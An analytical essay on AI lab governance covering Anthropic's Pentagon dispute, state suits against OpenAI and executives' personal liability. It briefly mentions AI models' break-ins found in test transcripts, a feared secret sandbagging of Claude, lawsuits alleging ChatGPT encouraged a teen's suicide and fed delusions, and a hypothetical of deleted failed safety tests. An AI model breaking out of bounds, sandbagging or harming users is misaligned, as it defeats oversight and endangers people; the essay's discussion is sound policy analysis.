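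When promises are enforced, companies can respond by making fewer of them. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, though there is no evidence that SB 53 influenced the decision. But a lawyer advising a laboratory would point out that a vague framework carries less legal risk than a precise one.

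Other provisions set minimum duties that apply regardless of a company's mission or promises. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties would stay the same if Google dropped DeepMind's mission, as it dropped its pledge on weapons. They are most valuable at a company like xAI, which gave up its legal commitment to the public in 2024. They make less difference at a laboratory that already tests its models carefully, though even there they protect the testing budget in a bad year.

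Legal duties can also cover matters outside the mission. Article 53 requires providers to have "a policy to comply with Union law on copyright", and in particular to respect authors who have reserved their rights against data mining. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's mission mentions authors. A company needs the policy even if its chief executive believes, perhaps correctly, that a model trained on every book ever written would do humanity more good than one trained on fewer. A Delaware director may not knowingly let the company break the law for profit, even if its certificate states a public benefit.

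## When leaders and governments disagree

Governments also make demands that no statute contains, and then the head of a laboratory has to decide whether to refuse.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, used it under terms that allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means the use of weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. The Pentagon seemed content with these terms. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern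 District of California, 2026).

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. The company also said that removing the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Its certificate of incorporation doesn't mention weapons or surveillance, so this was its leaders' interpretation of the mission, though a reasonable one.

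On February 24, 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's worries "understandable", and gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, to get Claude without the restrictions. The two threats don't fit together well, because Hegseth would be calling Claude too dangerous to use in one case and essential to national defence in the other.

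On February 26, Amodei refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide that access. He had already offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. He wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". He made the formal designation on March 3. The label is meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and the government had never applied it to an American company, according to Lin's March decision, reproduced in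 full in *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a memo to staff that reached the press, Amodei called that deal's safeguards "safety theater". Google accepted similar terms for Gemini in April.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two separate procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

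Lin, in California, suspended the measures in March and on August 27 ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, which violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo by an under secretary, Emil Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic can't reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and can't see what the Pentagon asks it. Lin also noted that on March 4, the morning after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about their draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here", which he would be unlikely to write to someone he thought was a saboteur.

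The federal appeals court in Washington instead ruled for the Pentagon on September 25, by two votes to one, under a 2018 procurement security law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" so that it wouldn't do things the Pentagon considered authorised, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

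Katsas had given the best argument for this fear at the hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported him saying that AI in three months' time "will be totally different from the AI of today". Anthropic can't alter the Claude that the Pentagon already has, but it trains the next version, which the Pentagon will want. Lin's answer was that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before they use it, and that the government never explained why those tests weren't enough. The tests might still miss a subtle change, but that would be true of any supplier's models, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI systems that nobody can fully inspect. The remaining question was whether Anthropic in particular would make such a change, and the evidence that it would was mostly that it had argued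 with the Pentagon in public.

The third judge, Karen Henderson, dissented. At the hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

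### What the refusal cost

For now the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, because in April the appeals court judges declined to suspend the designation while they considered it. Anthropic had told the court that it stood to lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges described the danger as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

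They were probably right about the size of the risk from that one designation, which was fairly small compared with Anthropic's revenue. But Lin had found in March that the government's measures as a whole would cripple the company, and her order suspending those measures may be one reason the company avoided that outcome.

The government was soon working with Anthropic again. In April Anthropic briefed officials on its Mythos model, and news outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were using it. In June the government used different powers to issue an export-control order that made Anthropic take two models offline. There is no good evidence that this order was further punishment for the refusal.

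Anthropic could refuse the government because most of its money comes from other sources. The Alan Turing Institute is funded mainly by the government, so it could not have refused its minister without risking most of its income.

### Florida asks a judge to stop OpenAI

On September 28, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). He had already sued the company that summer over ChatGPT's alleged connection to a mass shooting (Bonifacic, *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, 2026).

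In *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, Perry (2026) reports Uthmeier's claim that OpenAI has admitted it can't regulate its own technology. His timing was good, because OpenAI had begun its September pause three days earlier. That weekend, the two sides more or less agreed that training should wait for better safeguards, but they disagreed about who should decide when the safeguards were good enough. Uthmeier wanted someone other than OpenAI to decide. He had a point, since OpenAI seems to have ended its August pause too early.

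The order he asked for is harder to defend. Florida's request would have a state judge set the pace of research at a California company whose products people use worldwide, and decide what counts as an adequate guardrail. A shooting allegedly connected to an existing chatbot is also weak evidence about the dangers of a model nobody has built yet. And if courts treat a company's pause as an admission of guilt, other companies will have a reason to avoid pausing or to keep their pauses secret.

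Supporters of the request can reply that attorneys general have to use the courts because Congress has passed nothing. A judge would hear both sides in public, and OpenAI could appeal. That process is more open than the one OpenAI uses to decide to start training again.

Sam Altman's general answer to people who want stricter guardrails is that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. He said this in an October interview, quoted in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026), while explaining how OpenAI differs from Anthropic, and wasn't responding to Florida.

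The request was pending at the end of September. OpenAI had apparently resumed training by early December, so a judge probably has not ordered it to stop.

Altman was also under pressure not to slow down. Earlier in September, Austin writes, Trump threatened the frontier companies with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development. Telling a chief executive to defer to elected officials gives him little guidance when a state official wants him to stop and the president threatens to prosecute him for slowing down.

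### How the companies lobby

Leaders would rather influence a rule early than have to refuse to follow it later. Nearly all of them publicly favour regulation. Sundar Pichai wrote in 2020 that there was no question AI needed it. In May 2023 Altman asked senators to create an agency that would license powerful models, and that September Mark Zuckerberg told senators that Congress should support both innovation and safeguards.

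In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state sue those that didn't. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had happened, and got several of them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it.

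The same split appeared in 2025 over state AI laws. OpenAI and Google asked the White House for federal rules that would override state ones. But Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a federal safety agreement.

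A company can reasonably and sincerely prefer one federal law to fifty state ones, but OpenAI's enthusiasm for a federal law also faded. In May 2025, two years after proposing licences, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous.

AI companies and their leaders also spend money on elections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards, and a related group bought advertisements for Bores. Meta set up its own funds to elect state politicians friendly to the industry and planned to spend about $65 million.

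Of the four companies, Anthropic has spent money in the way that best matches its public statements, though this doesn't prove that its motives are pure. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused it of using fear to capture the regulators and get rules written that hurt its competitors. SB 53 is weak evidence for his claim, since its main duties don't apply to the start-ups that Anthropic would supposedly want to hold back. But the law mostly required things that Anthropic was already doing, so the company gave up little by supporting it.

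OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are now also writing their own rules. Austin describes a body they are building, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. It follows the FINRA model that Demis Hassabis proposed, but the companies would fund it and no government agency would oversee it.

Even a joint slowdown depends on the government's goodwill, because competitors that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. The White House accord seems to approve regular meetings about safety standards. However, the morning after the signing, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson revealed that his agency was investigating several of the companies, and days later Trump put him on the AI task force. Austin suspects that the administration will approve the cooperation it likes and keep the option of enforcing antitrust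 law against any that slows the industry down. That is a guess about motives, but the companies' lawyers presumably have to plan for it.

### Who should be able to refuse

The case for Amodei starts from a company's freedom to choose what it sells. He stated his limits in advance and in writing, kept negotiating, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth said there were many other vendors. Lin (2026) stressed in March that her order didn't require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from switching, so elected officials lost none of their authority over the military.

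"Lawful" is also a low standard for a new technology. Some kinds of AI surveillance may be legal only because no legislature has considered them yet. The people who build a model are often the first to know what it makes possible and where it fails, and voters can't form a view if the government punishes companies for sharing that knowledge. A leader who sincerely believes that a use would betray the mission, and who accepts losing the contract, is doing roughly what the mission was meant to ensure.

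The only brief on the appeals court's docket that supported the Pentagon came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks a supplier the military depends on creates dangerous uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses. Michael gave an example in a sworn declaration, saying Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations, but a general might reasonably dislike even this one.

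The argument gets stronger if we set aside Amodei's particular limits, which many people find sensible. Suppose that three companies make all the best models, and each chief executive writes his own list of forbidden uses. One of them thinks the military shouldn't defend a certain ally, so he forbids using his company's models for that too. The executives would then decide part of the country's defence policy through their terms of service, but voters couldn't remove them, and at Anthropic even the shareholders who bought in November couldn't remove the chief executive.

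The first case seems stronger in the actual dispute, because the Pentagon had alternatives and got one of them the same day. It would be weaker if Claude became irreplaceable, and the government's interest in Mythos suggests that this worry should be taken seriously. But the government could then ask Congress for a law on autonomous weapons or surveillance, or openly try to use the Defense Production Act and let a court decide whether the Act goes that far. Either would let the public argue about the policy itself, whereas Hegseth's designation mostly led to an argument about whether Anthropic was a saboteur.

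A leader must not do what Katsas fears. If Anthropic disliked a lawful use and secretly trained Claude to do it badly, it would be overruling elected officials without their knowledge, and no mission would excuse that. Refusing in public is close to the opposite, and punishing it might even make secret refusal more tempting.

Austin makes the same complaint as Hegseth, but about a chief executive who is too willing to take risks. "Nobody elected Altman to make that choice," she writes about his remark on accepting bad things. She cites polls in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed the technology down. The polls may overstate how much people would give up for safety, since respondents gave up nothing by saying they favoured it. She is still right that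 releasing a risky model affects people who never agreed to it, as does refusing a military contract, and that people who complain about unelected executives tend to object to only one of the two.

Election spending is harder to defend on democratic grounds than either. Amodei's refusal left Hegseth free to hire someone else, whereas laboratories and executives who pay to defeat or protect the legislator who sponsored a safety law are trying to influence who makes the rules for them. Anthropic can say that it entered the contest only after Brockman had, and that leaving one side unopposed would have been worse for its mission. That may be true, but laboratories give much the same argument for continuing to train models while their rivals do.

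## Personal liability of executives

Florida's lawsuit over ChatGPT names Sam Altman as well as OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) seeks to hold him "personally liable" for the harm the state says he caused Floridians. If Florida won, Altman would owe the money himself, though OpenAI or an insurer might pay it for him.

Suits like this are unusual because the law treats a company as a separate legal person. When a laboratory injures someone or breaks a rule, the laboratory normally pays. Its head may lose a job or a bonus, but is personally liable only for his or her own conduct. What a claimant must prove about that conduct depends on who is suing.

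| Who brings the case | What they must prove about the executive | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders, for the company | Disloyalty or bad faith; for officers, sometimes only gross negligence | An insurer |
| Injured people | Personal involvement in a wrongful act that caused the harm | The company or its insurer |
| Investors who relied on false statements | A materially false statement; outside a prospectus, also knowledge or recklessness | The company and its insurer |
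| Prosecutors | Usually knowledge or intent, beyond reasonable doubt | The company may cover a fine, but nobody else can serve a sentence |

Shareholders' suits, including those over the duty of oversight, rarely get past the early stages. Injured people face a different difficulty, because an executive isn't liable to them just for being in charge. In California, for example, they have to show that the executive directed, approved or took part in the wrongful act. Complaints against Altman therefore focus on decisions he allegedly made himself.

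In the United States, executives can be convicted of food and drug offences they didn't intend, but no comparable offence covers the head of a laboratory that releases a dangerous model. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, who ran a supermarket chain, over rats in one of its warehouses. Prosecutors only had to prove that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem. He was fined $250. In 2023 Paul Kruse, who ran the ice cream maker Blue Bell during its listeria outbreak, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour of the same kind and agreed to pay $100,000, after a jury had failed to agree on whether he had committed fraud.

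### Who pays in the end

Delaware lets a company reimburse its officers for legal costs, damages and criminal fines, provided they acted in good faith and reasonably thought they were serving the company. The company generally can't reimburse damages that an officer owes to it, since it would be returning the money it was owed, but directors' and officers' insurance can cover them. Policies usually exclude fraud once a court has established it, and many exclude claims over injury or death, which other company insurance may cover.

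*Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) reported 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or settlements out of their own pockets. Executives are more exposed than outside directors because they make more of the decisions. Most are probably well protected too, though, and the worst part of a lawsuit for a wealthy chief executive may be answering questions under oath.

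### The families' suits against Altman

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025 over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his parents. They claim wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Under strict product liability, a seller can owe damages for a defective product even if the seller was careful. The allegations against Altman mostly concern the release of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. The Raines say he brought the launch forward to beat Google and overruled safety staff who wanted more time for testing.

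OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It answered that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped 12 similar cases, including the Raines', and paused them until they had a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By December 1 there were 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The Raines' case was still pending, and the families were in court to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible at all, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

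Two other suits concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Both estates allege that ChatGPT fed Soelberg's delusions and that OpenAI and Altman are responsible. In April 2026 federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the suit by Soelberg's estate, Courthouse News reported. The defendants had argued that the federal court should give way to the similar case in state court, so the ruling doesn't mean that the judge thought Altman was at fault.

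### Florida and Texas

In theory, the attorneys general have an easier case to prove than the families. Florida is suing under its law against unfair and deceptive trade practices, which allows a fine of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. The law counts a violation as wilful if the defendant "knew or should have known" that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. To get those fines, Florida doesn't have to prove that Altman meant to deceive anyone or that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

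To hold Altman personally liable, Florida has to connect him to the conduct at issue. Its Attorney General alleges that he "personally directed" ChatGPT's design and safety policies and chose which features went into production. These allegations are also meant to give a Florida court jurisdiction over Altman, who lives in California. Dickerson (2026) reported that a federal judge sent the case back to state court in September 2026. Florida has also opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, according to Rinkerman (2026).

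Texas sued on October 23, also under a consumer law. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state too wants Altman held personally liable, and that it is seeking up to $10,000 per violation and a court-appointed expert to approve OpenAI's new models. The complaint opens with Altman's old remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. The remark is embarrassing, but it is poor evidence that he hid the risk, since he joked about it in public.

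The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, was then in a close race for the US Senate. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reported that Elon Musk, one of Altman's main competitors, was funding Paxton's campaign. This is a reason to wait for a judge to assess the claims, though it doesn't make them false.

Musk also sued Altman personally. Musk dropped his fraud claims shortly before the trial, according to *2 Fraud Claims Dropped From Upcoming Musk-OpenAI Trial* (Mealey's, 2026), and the court dismissed the rest because they were filed too late.

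### Character.AI's founders

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google to found Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters and companions. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company, both founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that the founders had left because Google thought their technology was too risky to release, and that they had then released it to children. Other families brought similar suits.

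Character.AI's main defence was that the First Amendment protects its chatbot's words as speech. According to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company also argued that product liability law doesn't cover a service or "intangible content and ideas". In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead and said she wasn't yet prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

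In January 2026, the company, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no court decided whether the founders were personally liable. Because the parties didn't disclose the terms, outsiders can't tell whether either founder paid anything.

### The French inquiry into Musk

The French case is criminal. Paris prosecutors were already investigating Musk's social network X over alleged abuse of its algorithms when Grok, xAI's chatbot, began producing sexual images of real people without their consent. In January 2026 they added the images to the inquiry. The offence carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to ma.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*. Police and Europol searched X's Paris office on February 3. By then the inquiry also covered Grok posts denying the Holocaust, according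 to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026).

Musk didn't appear when prosecutors summoned him for questioning on April 20. On May 7 they handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, three companies and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). In France this step requires serious or consistent evidence that someone took part in an offence. It isn't a conviction, and the judges may still drop the case. If Musk doesn't appear before them, they can issue a warrant that has the same effect. He denied the original accusations in 2025 and called the inquiry politically motivated.

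The judges had apparently not acted by late August. That month Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk*, reported that Johanna Brousse, who leads the prosecutors' cybercrime section, had a book due out in September that called for Musk's formal investigation. Publishing a book about a suspect during the case makes Musk's complaint about politics easier to believe. Still, this is the only one of these cases that could put the head of an AI laboratory in prison, and Musk's control of SpaceX's votes does not protect him from it.

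### What a public offering adds

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it files a registration statement, which the chief executive, the finance chief and most of the directors must sign. If the statement contains a materially false claim or leaves out something important, investors can sue everyone who signed it and every director. They don't have to prove that any of them knew about the error or omission. An executive can avoid liability by showing that he investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe what he signed.

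Dario Amodei had to sign Anthropic's. The directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust are also liable for it, but the trustees are not, because they do not sit on any board.

Investors who sue over speeches, interviews or later reports, rather than the prospectus, must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that it cost them money. The same rule covers private share sales, so OpenAI's investors could already sue Altman for fraud. A listing adds liability for the prospectus, regular signed reports and many more people with a reason to sue.

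Public claims about safety can also count as claims to investors. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in 2018, Boeing told the public that the aircraft was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that the company already knew of a safety problem with the aircraft's flight-control software. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million, and Dennis Muilenburg, its former chief executive, agreed to pay $1 million. Neither admitted nor denied the findings. The settlement was about what Boeing had told investors, so the SEC didn't have to show that Muilenburg had caused that crash or the one that followed.

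Suppose a laboratory's prospectus states that staff test every model before release, and a year later a newspaper finds that they skipped one. If the news pushes the shares below the offering price, investors could sue the chief executive even if the untested model never hurt anyone. But if a model does terrible harm and the share price doesn't move, they have no loss to sue over. Vague promises like "we take safety seriously" are fairly safe, because courts don't expect investors to rely on them.

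### One failed test under two sets of rules

Britain introduced the Senior Managers Regime in 2016 to make bank executives personally accountable, after a banking crisis in which many leaders had avoided blame by saying that decisions were collective or that nobody had told them. A bank must give each important area to a named senior manager, whom a regulator has approved, and write down what that person is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, but only if it proves that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

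The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in the United States in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify each quarterly and annual report. They must state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no materially false statement, and that they have set up controls to bring important information to them and checked that the controls work. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can face up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the violation is wilful.

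Suppose a laboratory allows a release only if the model refuses all 200 test requests for help with a biological weapon. The model helps with four. The researcher in charge decides that those four requests were badly worded, deletes them and reports a pass. The chief executive sees one slide and approves the release.

Under British-style rules, the laboratory would already have told a regulator who was responsible for testing, for example its head of safety. The regulator would ask her who was allowed to delete results and whether anyone checked the deletions. If she had no answer, she could be personally liable even though she had never heard about the four questions. The researcher could be penalised for acting without due care. The chief executive would have to show that he had delegated the job to someone competent and supervised her properly.

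Under Sarbanes-Oxley, nothing would happen until the next quarterly report. If the report claimed that every model had passed its tests, and this was important to investors, the chief executive and finance chief would have certified a false statement. They could reply that they hadn't known, and the SEC would then ask whether their controls should have alerted them to the deletion. If the report didn't mention testing and investors had no reason to care, the certifications wouldn't help hold them accountable. At Google, Sundar Pichai would certify the report as chief executive, though he is not closely involved in testing. The head of Google DeepMind would not certify it.

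The British model fits this failure better because under it a named person is responsible before anything goes wrong. It would also require a laboratory to draw up something close to the governance map that Rosenbacke and colleagues want. But it needs a regulator that approves managers and examines their work, and no such regulator exists for AI.

### Did the finance rules change conduct?

In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. This is weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own supervisor.

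Penalties have been rare. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that the bank was treating as whistleblowing, but he kept his job. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 for failing to supervise a supplier properly before a computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. Abarca's case is the closest to the situation of an AI laboratory's head, because he was held responsible for a technical system that his staff and suppliers had told him was ready.

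Personal liability has had mixed results in the United States. The first chief executive tried for false certification under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although all five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that after the Act companies manipulated their accounts less but did more to raise profits by changing the business itself, for instance by cutting research spending. Managers seem to have become more careful about what they signed and found another way to reach the same profit figures. Heads of AI laboratories who had to certify test results might similarly report the results honestly but choose easier tests.

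### The argument over personal penalties

Giorgos Tsetis, who co-founded a company that sells hair-growth supplements, argues for personal liability from experience. He wrote in Fortune that being legally responsible for his products kept him awake at night, "And that was a good thing." In *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) argues that personal liability makes executives worry about risks beyond those a checklist tells them to test. He wants consequences for leaders who release a system they know poses serious risks, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems. He invests in Anthropic and xAI, whose leaders would be subject to these rules.

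His claim that nobody at the top is personally accountable is too strong, given the lawsuits and the securities rules. But he is right about the incentives, because an executive who stands to make billions from a release may risk very little by approving it.

One objection is that an AI system's behaviour has too many causes to blame on one person. Thousands of employees shape a model, and what it does also depends on the user. In the Raine case, for example, a jury would have to separate the effect of ChatGPT from years of illness, and then Altman's decisions from everybody else's. This is a good reason not to hold executives liable for every injury, but a weaker objection to penalties for specific conduct, such as approving a false test report. The British regulators fined Abarca for poor supervision without having to trace any customer's loss to him.

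Personal penalties can also produce scapegoats. Abarca was the only person fined over TSB's migration, and he wasn't the chief executive. A laboratory might likewise make its head of safety responsible for every test but give her no power to stop a release. Executives should be liable for the decisions they control. OpenAI's framework gives Altman or his delegate the final decision on releases, so Altman should answer for those, and the head of safety should answer for the accuracy of the results he saw. The chief executive can also become the scapegoat, because an ambitious prosecutor gets more attention by suing Altman than by suing the manager who made the mistake.

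A more serious worry is that executives will avoid learning about risks, perhaps on their lawyers' advice, if they are liable only for what they knew. Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins in 2026 only because it chose to search its own test transcripts. A chief executive facing prison for known dangers might have decided against the search, and the break-ins would have gone undiscovered.

The reasonable-steps test partly discourages executives from ignoring possible problems, because not looking for them can itself be a failure to take reasonable steps. But it also encourages executives to collect memos that prove their diligence, which isn't quite the same as being careful. A law could go further by protecting leaders who search for problems and report them promptly, and punishing those who lie about what they found. This would cover less than Tsetis wants, but it would give executives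 who fear liability a reason to investigate.

The size of the penalty matters too. Muilenburg's $1 million penalty was small compared with the roughly $62 million he left Boeing with. In 2018 Musk settled with the SEC over a tweet that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. He paid $20 million, which he could easily afford, and gave up the chairmanship of Tesla for at least three years. Losing a position probably hurts such executives more than a fine. American courts can already bar someone who commits securities fraud from running a listed company, but no American law lets them do the same to someone who knowingly releases a dangerous model.
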